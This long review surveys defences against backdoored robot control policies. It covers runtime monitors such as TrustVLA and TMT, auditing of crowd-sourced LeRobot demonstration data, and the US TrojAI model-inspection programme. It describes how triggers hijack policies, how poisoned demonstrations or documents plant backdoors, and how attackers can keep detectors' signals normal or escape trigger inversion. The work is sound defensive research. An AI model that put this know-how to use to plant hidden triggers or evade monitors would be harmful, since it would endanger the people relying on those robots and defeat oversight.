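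TrustVLA first estimates how much evidence the network has gathered about each part of the scene. A VLA built on a language model has an output layer that scores the $V$ entries in its vocabulary. TrustVLA applies this layer to each token at every stage of processing, takes the exponential of each score and adds them up to get the total evidence $E$. It then calculates an uncertainty

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

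which is 0.5 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Fu and colleagues use this as a warning signal and do not treat it as a true probability. In a normal scene, it varies from patch to patch. In the backdoored policies they studied, a trigger made it nearly uniform across the image in the later layers.

The proposed explanation is that the trigger adds the same strong signal to many tokens, which drowns out the differences between them. There is a mathematical proof that this would flatten the uncertainty, but it assumes such a shared signal, so it does not establish that every backdoor works this way.

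TrustVLA combines five such measurements into a score $R$, each scaled by its normal variation in the clean runs. The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the clean scores plus a safety margin. If $R$ stays below the threshold, TrustVLA passes the image to the policy unchanged.

If $R$ exceeds it, TrustVLA searches for the cause. It picks out patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole, and groups them into candidate regions of at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image. It then hides one region at a time and recalculates $R$. A region counts as the trigger only if hiding it brings $R$ back to normal. This check helps because an object can attract attention just by being relevant to the task. TrustVLA fills in the chosen region from its surroundings and passes the image to the policy. If no region passes the test, the intended response is to stop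 the robot.

The main tests used OpenVLA on the four LIBERO task sets with two backdoors, BadVLA and the implant from Zhou and colleagues, which had already been through clean fine-tuning. Each backdoor had 2,000 runs with the trigger and 2,000 without.

| | BadVLA | Implant that survives fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered runs detected | 1,989 of 2,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Clean runs with a false alarm | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
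| Task success with trigger, no defence | 0% | 0% |
| Task success with trigger, TrustVLA | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Task success without trigger, TrustVLA | 97.0% | 95.7% |

There were no false alarms in 2,000 runs, so the true rate on these tasks is probably below 0.2%. A low rate depends on having enough clean data. In a separate analysis of saved measurements, the false-alarm rate was 17% with five clean samples and 2.5% with 40.

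Finding the trigger's exact position was harder than detecting its effect. Giving the system the BadVLA trigger's position raised task success from 90.2% to 96.1%. In one diagnostic test on LIBERO-10, the remaining failures were concentrated in two cluttered tasks that required placing objects close together.

The results were weaker on a physical robot with the $\pi_{0.5}$ policy, which was tested on two tasks with 30 runs per condition. With the trigger present and no defence, the robot succeeded once in each task. With TrustVLA, it succeeded 15 times in a task with toy strawberries and 24 times in a task with blocks. The same backdoored policy succeeded 17 and 28 times without a trigger.

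The strawberry task also shows that a backdoor can harm ordinary performance. A policy without the backdoor succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, and the backdoored one succeeded in 17. A buyer with both policies might well have noticed a gap that large, but most buyers will have only the suspect one.

In simulation, the policy took just over 100 milliseconds to produce each set of movements. TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds on clean runs and 16 to 50 on triggered ones. The second range is an average over all decisions, but TrustVLA searched for a trigger in only 3% to 8% of them, so the published figures imply that each search takes about 0.4 seconds. That delay could matter if the arm is already moving towards something fragile.

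Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on two backdoored policies designed to evade the monitor. It detected all 50 triggered runs of each policy and raised no false alarms in 50 clean runs of each. The researchers present this as a small diagnostic test and do not claim that the method resists attackers who know how it works.

### TMT: raising alarms on unfamiliar tasks

Bera and TrustVLA both learn what is normal from clean runs in the setting where the robot will work. But a general-purpose robot will also receive new tasks, and a monitor that treats everything new as an attack would be useless. The same difficulty arises with circuits, where Xiao, Xu and colleagues found that trojan classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar designs.

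*TMT* describes a detector for this situation. The defender needs access to the policy's internal values and trusted, trigger-free runs, successful or not, on some of the robot's tasks. The defender does not need an untampered copy of the policy or examples of the trigger.

The detector has two parts. One learns what the tokens normally look like as they enter the main network. During training, it receives a mixture of real tokens $X$ and random noise, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the tokens. When it later receives tokens with no noise added, the best prediction is $-X$, because the noise averages zero. The score is therefore

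$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, c) \rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where $f$ is the prediction, $c$ is the average token from the policy's previous decision, $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each. For familiar tokens the two terms nearly cancel out and the score is low. Unfamiliar tokens give a higher score.

The other part learns how tokens normally change from one layer to the next. It predicts each change from the earlier layer's tokens and measures the error. TMT raises an alarm when either part's score exceeds its threshold, set from clean runs held out from training.

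Before TMT can monitor new tasks, it has to detect a suspicious run on a familiar one. Its first part flags the run, its second part confirms it, and TMT then selects the pair of layers with the most abnormal error to monitor. The results on new tasks therefore apply to a robot that has already had one detected incident. If a buyer installs TMT on a new robot and the trigger first appears during an unfamiliar task, TMT will not yet have selected which layers to monitor.

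In the main simulation test, the detectors learned from three LIBERO-10 tasks and monitored the other seven. Each policy carried one of three backdoors: BadVLA, GoBA (which directs the robot to a different object) or DropVLA (a later version of TabVLA). The table also gives results for detectors that were given clean runs from every task.

| Backdoor | Test tasks | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
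|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Familiar | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVLA | New | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Familiar | 95.4% | 0.6% | 18.6% | 22.2% |
| GoBA | New | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | Familiar | 100% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| DropVLA | New | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA did very well against BadVLA but badly against the other two backdoors, GoBA and DropVLA. Unfamiliar tasks cannot be the main reason, since it also did badly on familiar ones. More likely, GoBA and DropVLA do not leave the internal signs that TrustVLA detects. The TMT team adapted and ran the rival methods itself and describes the comparison as post hoc, so the exact gap is somewhat uncertain.

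TMT's own results depended heavily on the incident. On new tasks, the part that examines incoming tokens detected only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs on its own. The part that tracks changes between layers, which TMT adjusts after the incident, detected 83.4% and 73.6%, the same as the full system. A defender who has not had an incident should not expect to match the figures in the table.

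New tasks also made it difficult to choose an alarm threshold, because the normal score for a new task is unknown. STRIP gave most triggered GoBA runs higher scores than clean ones, but its threshold was too high, so it detected only 4% of the triggered runs on new tasks. When the threshold was set using clean runs from every task, STRIP detected 80%.

Even TMT's false-alarm rate of 8.6% for GoBA would be hard to tolerate. A robot that performed 200 new jobs a day would raise about 17 false alarms. An owner who responded by ignoring alarms or raising the threshold would stop fewer real attacks.

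An alarm must also come in time. TMT flagged BadVLA at the first decision after the trigger appeared, and GoBA almost as quickly. For DropVLA on new tasks, the average delay was 5.7 decisions, each covering several movements, so the gripper may already have dropped what it was holding. The token check seems to add little computing time, about 3 milliseconds per decision, but the defender also has to train two small networks for each policy.

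### A perfect score on a real arm, and the triggers left out

On a physical robot, TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms. The team ran $\pi_{0.5}$ with the GoBA backdoor on a WidowX arm, trained the detector on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others. *TMT* reports 30 trials per test task. Other detectors in the same test had false-alarm rates such as 8.33% and 26.67%, which both correspond to whole numbers of runs only if at least 60 runs were clean. There were therefore probably 60 clean runs and 60 triggered ones. With 60 clean runs, TMT's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

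The test may also have been easy, since RND, a generic novelty detector, got the same perfect score using only readings of the robot's own state. In simulation, RND had detected fewer than 1% of GoBA runs on new tasks and raised false alarms on 37% of clean ones. TrustVLA detected none of the triggered runs on the real arm, contrary to what its own tests would suggest. These differences suggest that results depend at least as much on the particular backdoor, tasks and robot as on the quality of the detector.

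The physical test covered one backdoor, triggered by an object. Fu and colleagues list several cases in which they do not claim that TrustVLA can restore normal behaviour:

- triggers that are not visual, such as a phrase in the instruction
- a visual change that affects the whole image, such as a colour filter
- a trigger that is part of an object the robot needs for its task
- conditions very different from those in the clean runs
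- an attacker who knows the method and keeps the internal signals looking normal

In the AttackVLA tests, a phrase alone was enough to trigger BackdoorVLA, with no object present, and the average attack success rate was 67%. Bera and TrustVLA edit the camera image, so they cannot erase a phrase. TMT does not assume that the trigger is visual, but the DropVLA trigger in its tests combined a word with a mark in the image, so the tests do not show how well it would detect a phrase alone. Erasing the trigger also fails when it is part of the task. If the trigger is the cup the robot has to pick up, removing it from the image makes the task impossible, and the best outcome is that the robot stops.

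Syeda and Elmahallawy reported that in 2 of 12 simulated test cases, backdoors escaped all three defences they tried. Those defences were general-purpose and did not include Bera, TrustVLA or TMT.

### What can be checked before the robot runs

Bera, TrustVLA and TMT all work while the robot is operating, and none of them can certify a checkpoint beforehand or help a buyer decide whether to accept it. If the trigger never appears, they have nothing to detect, so a month without alarms is not evidence that the policy is clean. They can still reduce the harm from a backdoor, much like the chip protections that NSA accepts even though those leave a malicious function in place.

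Fu and colleagues included one method that examines the weights before use, called weight-change auditing. It compares a suspect checkpoint with a clean version of the model it came from, ranks the parts of the network by how much they changed, and resets the 20% that changed most to their original values. This resembles comparing a chip with a golden reference, but it is much less precise, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights and a large change may be harmless.

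The audit was meant to repair the policy rather than pass or fail it, but the repair was unreliable. After the audit, BadVLA's trigger still eliminated 99.9% of the policy's normal task success. For the implant that survives fine-tuning, the average loss was 60.1%, ranging from 21% on the Spatial tasks to 99% on the Goal tasks. The method also requires a clean original for comparison. The researchers had one because they planted the backdoors themselves, but a buyer whose supplier tampered with the base model would not.

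Fu and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, which removes suspicious units from the network. The pruned policy failed every task in the one complete set of 500 clean runs. The US programme TrojAI studies methods that inspect a finished model without trying to repair it.

Repair looks more promising once someone has found the trigger. *TMT* ran each backdoored policy in two copies of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. It then trained a new copy of the policy to respond to both scenes with the movements the original made in the scene without the trigger. Task success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, while success without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. *TMT* calls these results preliminary. The method needs no clean copy of the policy, but it needs scenes that contain the trigger, so it cannot remove a backdoor nobody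 has discovered.

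## Open robot demonstration collections: what can be checked before training

Bera, TrustVLA and TMT can act only after a trigger has appeared in front of the robot. A developer who trains a policy on other people's recordings can try to stop a backdoor earlier by examining the demonstrations, which consist of video and tables of numbers. But the large collections are too big for most developers to watch in full, and a planted demonstration may look like any other.

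### Who contributes and what a record contains

The 21 institutions behind Open X-Embodiment are a small, identifiable group, although they wrote in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) that they hoped to add more contributors. They also distribute checkpoints trained on the collection, so a doctored recording could affect people who download only a model.

LeRobot's datasets come from a much wider group. Anyone with an account can publish one on the Hub, Hugging Face's website for hosting models and data. The number of robotics datasets there grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, and robotics became the largest dataset category, according to Hugging Face (2026). It was still among the fastest-growing categories in May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026).

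Most of these datasets are tiny. The table uses counts by Cadene and colleagues for datasets in the LeRobot format. The first three robots are research and industrial arms, and the last two are cheap hobby arms.

| Robot | Datasets | Demonstrations | Average per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 588 | 926,776 | 1,576 |
| xArm | 74 | 450,329 | 6,086 |
| KUKA | 3 | 419,784 | 139,928 |
| SO-100 | 5,161 | 78,510 | 15 |
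| SO-101 | 3,965 | 58,299 | 15 |

A developer could find out who recorded three KUKA datasets. Doing the same for more than 9,000 hobby datasets would take far more work, though together they contain far fewer demonstrations.

Hugging Face's format guide, *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, describes three sets of files in each dataset. The first holds the robot's joint positions (its state), the commands it received (its actions) and the time of each reading. The second holds the video from each camera. The third holds the written task instruction, the frame rate and the points where each demonstration starts and ends.

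### Checks on upload and before training

A contributor can record demonstrations and publish them with a single command, and the guide describes no review in between. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that a scanner checks every file each time someone changes a repository. Hugging Face also searches for leaked passwords and keys, and for malicious code in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. These scans protect the computer that opens a file, but a doctored demonstration can pass all of them because it needs no malicious code.

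Contributors also get advice from Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025), which recommends two camera views, steady lighting, about 30 frames a second and a clear description of the task. The LeRobot team wrote it after finding datasets with missing task descriptions, ambiguous camera names, deleted files and demonstrations only one frame long. The advice is meant to produce better policies, and a dataset that follows all of it could still be sabotaged.

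People who merge community datasets do further cleaning. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* describes a collection of 50,622 demonstrations from 235 contributors and 46 types of robot. The team started with 851 datasets and kept 791. It removed 15 to 20 because video files were missing and 10 to 15 because of incompatible data types, which leaves at least 25 removals unexplained. The description mentions only technical faults, such as errors that crash training or video frames that don't match their timestamps.

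Some users check more before they train. To prepare data for the model described in *Pi0.5 Action Expert Adaptation for SO-100/101 Multi-Task Manipulation*, justinstrong wrote a program that opened every data file in the relevant part of that collection, counted its rows and confirmed that both videos existed. Some datasets contained fewer frames than their metadata stated. The program also dropped demonstrations shorter than 5 seconds or longer than 60. The whole process took about two minutes.

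The same user then allowed at most 200 demonstrations per task and 200 per contributor, which left 10,155 demonstrations from 186 contributors. The user wanted variety, since one person had supplied 1,916 recordings of moving a chess piece. The contributor limit also improves security somewhat by limiting how much one account can add. But 200 demonstrations are still 2% of the final set, and one person can open several accounts.

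A brief search found no published audit of a public robot dataset for planted triggers, though one may exist. The published checks described here look for broken or poor recordings.

### Testing whether a demonstration is consistent

A demonstration contains several records of the same event, and an auditor can compare them. If the arm received a command to move left, the joint readings should change accordingly and the video should show the arm moving left. A mismatch could mean that someone edited the commands or the video afterwards. It could also come from a badly synchronised camera, which is common enough in community data that an auditor would have to investigate many innocent cases.

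This comparison doesn't help if the attacker records a real robot doing the wrong thing. If the instruction is to pick up a bowl and the person steering the robot picks up a cup, the commands, joint readings and video all agree with one another, and only the instruction doesn't match. Comparing the instruction with the video is therefore probably the most useful of these checks against a planted task, but it requires a good instruction. The LeRobot team found instructions that were empty, consisted only of "Hold" or "Up", or still contained placeholder text.

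People can repair the instructions by hand, as a team did for the 128 datasets in Hugging Face's *community dataset v1*. A model that reads images and text could do more of this work. Data vendor Claru's catalogue page, *Community Curated v0*, lists a collection of 52,507 demonstrations annotated with such a model's verdicts. This might make the instruction check practical on a large scale, but the model is grading quality, and a skilful demonstration of the wrong task might still get a good grade.

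An auditor can also replay the recorded commands on a simulated robot and check whether it ends up in the recorded position. This is fairly easy for demonstrations originally made in a simulator. For a recording of a real robot, the auditor has to rebuild the scene first, because the LeRobot format does not require three-dimensional models of the objects in it. Without those models, replay can test the arm's path but not whether an object such as a cup would have moved as shown.

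Replay and comparison of the commands with the video may also miss deliberate sabotage. Both check whether the recorded movement is physically plausible, and a harmful movement can be plausible.

Statistical tests look for demonstrations that differ from the rest, for example in length, speed or smoothness. They can find careless tampering, but they also penalise good demonstrations that are unusual. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it. DemInf, an existing filter that favours varied but predictable demonstrations, rated the pick-up method as lower quality because it varied more. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable, policies trained on the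 filtered data kept sliding it. A saboteur who made smooth, repetitive recordings might score well on such a filter.

### Tracing a failure back to the data

Agia and colleagues developed CUPID to improve a policy's performance, not to find sabotage. It estimates how each demonstration affected the policy's successes and failures, so a developer can remove the harmful ones.

CUPID gauges each demonstration's effect on the policy using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Measuring the effect directly would mean removing the demonstration, retraining the policy and testing it again. For 500 demonstrations, that would take 500 training runs.

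The developer first trains a policy, runs it a number of times and marks each run as a success or a failure. For every step in those runs, CUPID estimates how much each step of each demonstration encouraged the robot's action. It then combines these estimates into one score per demonstration:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

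Here $\xi$ is the demonstration, $\tau$ is a test run and $H$ is its number of steps. $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term $\psi$ estimates how giving more weight to the demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$ would change the log probability of the robot's action $a'$ in situation $s'$. In practice, CUPID averages over the recorded test runs. A demonstration that mainly made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low score. The developer chooses how many demonstrations to remove and drops the lowest-scoring ones.

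The most relevant result for backdoors came from a task in which a real arm had to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally, or in another direction if a second book lay on top. In the training data, the horizontal pull happened to appear more often in front of a white background. The policy partly learned to respond to the background, so in tests with a white background it often pulled horizontally and made the top book fall. It succeeded in 44% of runs. CUPID traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and a policy trained on the rebalanced data succeeded in 84%. Each figure is approximate because it comes from 25 runs, but the improvement is large.

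The white background worked much like an accidental trigger. But CUPID had an advantage that an auditor looking for a backdoor would lack, because the background was present in every test and the failures were visible. A planted trigger would probably be absent from the runs that CUPID analyses, so the planted demonstrations might seem harmless or even useful. If the trigger did appear and someone recorded the result, CUPID might trace the failure to the responsible demonstrations. This is an inference, since none of the six tasks in the study's main experiments involved poisoned data.

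CUPID also worked on the recycling-bin task, where the original policy failed every time after the change in weight, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. Demo-SCORE, which learns to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, could not be used there because the original policy had no successful runs. On the bookshelf task, Demo-SCORE wrongly attributed failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

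Calculating the scores for a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy. Removing data can also make the policy worse, as dropping almost any demonstration did in one simulated task. A low score is not evidence of sabotage, because an honest contributor's clumsy recording can also get one.

### What a random sample misses

An auditor who cannot watch everything might watch a random sample. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested backdoors in VLAs with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. At that rate, a dataset of 500 contains five poisoned demonstrations. Suppose the auditor watches 50. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is

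$$\frac{\binom{495}{50}}{\binom{500}{50}} \approx 0.59$$

The auditor misses all five about 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to watch 225 demonstrations, or 45% of the dataset.

Including a poisoned demonstration in the sample helps only if the auditor recognises it. An auditor who watched all 500 demonstrations but had a one-in-ten chance of recognising each poisoned one would also miss all five about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). For subtle sabotage, better ways to judge each recording may therefore help more than a larger sample.

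Huang and colleagues' attacker also controlled the fine-tuning, so someone who could only contribute data might need to supply more than 1% of the demonstrations, or might achieve less with the same share. The most successful earlier attack used ordinary training on the mixed data. At the 1% rate, it made the robot complete the attacker's task in only 15.5% of triggered runs on average, but it made the robot fail its assigned task in about 78%. A 1% share can therefore be dangerous even without special training.

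Buyers of chips also inspect samples from incoming lots, and the arithmetic is the same. If 1% of the chips in a lot are infected and go undetected, about 1% of the products built with them will contain a bad chip. But poisoned demonstrations all help to train one policy, so even if they make up only 1% of the collection, every robot that runs that policy may have the backdoor. A defect rate that a chip buyer could tolerate might therefore be unacceptable in training data. This comparison is an inference from how the two products are made.

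A chip inspector can compare each sample with a design file, but an auditor of robot demonstrations has only the instruction and a general idea of how the task should look.

The auditor's one clear advantage is being able to review every demonstration, since watching a recording does not destroy it. The 50,622 demonstrations in the merged community collection last 251.5 hours, which one person could watch in a little over six working weeks. A company about to deploy thousands of robots could reasonably spend that time. At the same average length of 18 seconds, a million demonstrations would take about 5,000 hours to watch, or well over two years of full-time work.

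### Why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share

Limiting untrusted data to a small percentage of a collection can give false reassurance, at least for language models, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The larger models received more clean text, as is usual.

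At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Limiting poisoned text to 0.001% of the training text would have prevented the attack on the smallest models, but would have allowed about six times as much poisoned text as the attack needed on the largest.

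When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Diluting a suspect contribution with clean data may therefore help less than expected.

Suppose the same were true of robots, and a collection let each contributor supply up to 0.1% of its demonstrations. The limit would be 50 demonstrations in a collection of 50,000 and 1,000 in a collection of a million. If an attack needed 250, the limit would prevent a single contributor from carrying it out in the smaller collection but not in the larger one. A fixed limit, such as justinstrong's 200 per contributor, does not loosen as the collection grows.

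If the number of poisoned demonstrations stayed fixed as collections grew, random sampling would also become less effective. If five of the 50,622 demonstrations in the community collection were poisoned, a random sample of 50 would miss all five 99.5% of the time. The auditor would have to watch nearly 23,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one.

Souly and colleagues did not test robots, and their result may not carry over to them. Their backdoors caused fairly simple changes in behaviour, such as producing gibberish, switching from English to German or answering a harmful request. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. A robot carrying out an attacker's task has to reach for, grasp and place an object while responding to its camera images, which is arguably more complex.

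A demonstration is also a different unit from a document. Demonstrations in the community collection average about 513 video frames, and a policy may learn from nearly every one. A few poisoned demonstrations might therefore have the same effect as hundreds of poisoned documents in a language model's training data, or the frames might be so similar that each demonstration counts for little more than one example. Huang and colleagues' main comparison does not settle this, because it kept the poisoned share at 1% and did not vary the amount of clean data separately. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) directly studies how few poisoned demonstrations it takes to backdoor a VLA and what this means for open platforms where a single malicious contributor could supply them.

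## TrojAI: the US programme to inspect finished models

A robotics group that downloads a checkpoint may receive none of the demonstrations used to train it, so it can examine only the weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to work on this problem. Its teams could often identify backdoored models with few errors when the models were small and the teams had many similar clean and backdoored models to learn from. They did far worse on the last set of large language models. That result may be the better guide to VLAs, which are also large, but TrojAI never tested one.

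### Why IARPA looked at finished models

IARPA considers it impractical to secure or monitor the vast public datasets that AI developers use (*TrojAI*, IARPA's programme page). Many developers also start from a model that someone else has published, and a backdoor in that model might survive their own training. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), adds that organisations often acquire models when they can see little or none of the training data.

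TrojAI therefore concentrated on what a buyer can do with the finished model, and did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data. It also set aside backdoors built into a network's structure (the arrangement of its layers and operations). Reese and colleagues reason that a buyer can compare the structure with the published design and ask about any difference. So a downloaded policy may have something like a golden reference for its structure, though not for its weights.

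The programme at first aimed only to detect backdoors. In 2022 IARPA added the goal of removing them, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Theoretical work had also suggested that removal might avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection.

### Blind tests at NIST

NIST and its partners built 27 datasets containing 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them backdoored. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a backdoored classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign if there is a yellow square on it. Later rounds covered language, malware detection, simulated agents and language models with up to nine billion weights.

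In a typical detection round, the teams received a set of models labelled as clean or backdoored, which they used to build their detectors. NIST kept a second set on its own computers, so the teams could not inspect those models by hand. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on the hidden models without an internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Most rounds also had a third set, which NIST used to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second set by submitting repeatedly.

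The main score in later rounds was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. A buyer with a single checkpoint needs a yes or no, and a detector can rank well without giving a clear answer. In one round, six detectors from the same team had an average ROC-AUC of 0.999. Their average cross-entropy, which rises as a detector gives the right answer a lower probability, was 0.448. A detector would get that score by giving the right answer a probability of only 64% every time, and would score 0.69 by always answering "50%".

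### Weight analysis

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical signs of a backdoor without running the model. The inspector collects many models already known to be clean or backdoored and reduces each one to a list of numbers, such as the mean, spread and largest values of the weights in each layer. The inspector then trains a classifier to recognise the combinations typical of backdoored models and applies it to the suspect model.

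One team used individual weights directly. It chose the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored models and calculated the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot T+b)}}$$

where $T$ is the list of chosen weights in the suspect model, and $w$ and $b$ are values learned from the labelled models.

This approach needs no input data and can be very fast. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which led one of the four research teams, needed about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in the first round of simulated agents. A round of object detectors, which find and label objects in images, took 34 hours because the program extracted many more features.

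The difficult part is getting the labelled models. Like the clean chips in power fingerprinting, they show how much normal products vary. But clean chips from the same masks should be nearly alike, while two clean networks trained from different random starting points can have very different weights, and can even contain equivalent units in a different order. The model inspector also needs examples of backdoored models, whereas a chip inspector with a golden reference needs no examples of trojans. This comparison is an inference from how the methods work.

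Inspection is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known one, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and study only the changes. This subtraction raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round, but made no difference in two rounds with simulated agents.

Models trained from random starting points have their units in arbitrary order, and sorting the weights by size helped to deal with this. For one set of image classifiers, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For another set, probably fine-tuned from a common original, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 because it discards each weight's position. An inspector therefore has to know something about a model's history to choose the right method.

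ICSI also found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, which are harder to notice than the bigger changes a small network needs. Larger models also produce more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. ICSI warns that its comparison mixed different network designs, so size may not explain the whole decline.

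### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from its effect. The inspector takes some clean inputs and picks a wrong answer that an attacker might want. An optimiser then adds a pattern to those inputs and repeatedly adjusts it to push the model towards that answer, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. If a small pattern reliably produces that answer across many different inputs, it may be the trigger or something close to it.

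The inspector needs the weights, a few clean inputs and an idea of what form the trigger takes, because a search for small patches may miss a colour filter over the whole image. An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade the search. A team at Indiana University showed that a backdoor modified in this way could escape gradient-based inversion and still work.

The search is slow because the inspector doesn't know which wrong answer to try. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, starts with many candidate answers and spends most of its time on the promising ones. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. The search was even slower for object detectors, where any object in a scene might be the attacker's target. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, and the programme allowed ten minutes. A new scanner, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds.

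An attacker could want a robot policy to make almost any movement, so there is no short list of wrong answers to try. Adapting trigger inversion to VLAs would therefore require defining harmful behaviour first. This is an inference, as TrojAI did not attempt such an adaptation.

### Results by domain

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in some of the rounds.

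| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not given |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Not given | 1.00 |

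In the two object-detection rounds, how well trojan detection worked depended heavily on the choice of models. The first round's models shared one dataset and two network designs, so a classifier could learn what their weights normally looked like. In the second round, which used several datasets and designs, weight analysis did much worse and trigger inversion only slightly worse. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

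The perfect score on language models should be treated with more caution, because it came from only 12 hidden models. Their backdoors were also easier to detect because they used a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, which the models had learned thoroughly. Given the first word of a trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", a backdoored model would supply the other two. The winning scanner, BAIT, exploited a similar weakness to search for the fixed response instead of the trigger, by checking whether one word made the next unusually predictable.

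The evaluators then made the backdoors less rigid. In the October 2024 round, a triggered model might answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product, worded differently each time. The teams had 11 labelled models to learn from, and NIST tested their detectors on 136 hidden ones. No detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The final report describes the security of large language models as an unsolved problem and says their huge number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

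### Simulated agents

The four rounds closest to robot control used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

In LavaWorld, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square without stepping into lava. It observes only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. The trigger, a change to these observations that could not occur in the normal simulation, made the agent walk into the lava. Randomized LavaWorld placed the lava at random and used a trigger that could occur naturally, a cross of five lava squares. This trigger is more realistic because an attacker can more easily arrange objects in front of a robot than alter its sensor signals.

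Colorful Memory tested whether a backdoor could depend on something the agent had seen earlier. The agent starts in a room with an object, goes down a corridor and has to turn towards a matching object at the end. A particular pattern of wall colours made it turn towards the wrong object, although the pattern was out of view by then.

The Safety Gymnasium round came closest to a physical robot. A simulated vehicle, which steered by driving its left and right wheels independently, had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle using distance readings from all around it. Other objects moved at random, but if they moved in a certain formation, such as flanking or following the vehicle, a backdoored agent steered for the obstacle instead of the target. Because the trigger was how these objects moved over time, a search for suspicious patches in a single camera image would not find it.

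| Round | Labelled agents given to teams | Hidden test agents | Detectors in the analysis | Their mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 222 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages overstate how well a typical submission performed, because the analysis covered only detectors that met quality criteria, including a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85. The analysis left out the original LavaWorld round, where the best reported score was 1.00.

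One successful detector, from the research institute SRI, measured how sensitive an agent's decisions were to each part of its input. Sensing nearby lava made a clean agent much less inclined to move towards it. A backdoored agent lacked this aversion even when the trigger was absent. SRI trained a classifier on such measurements from LavaWorld, where it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It scored 0.98 without adjustment in Randomized LavaWorld, which used a different trigger.

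This is encouraging for robotics because the inspector does not have to guess the trigger. An inspector might similarly check whether a robot policy avoids collisions less strongly than it should. But these simulations had one obvious danger, and the payload was to seek it out. A policy trojaned to put the wrong object in the pot might still respond normally to danger.

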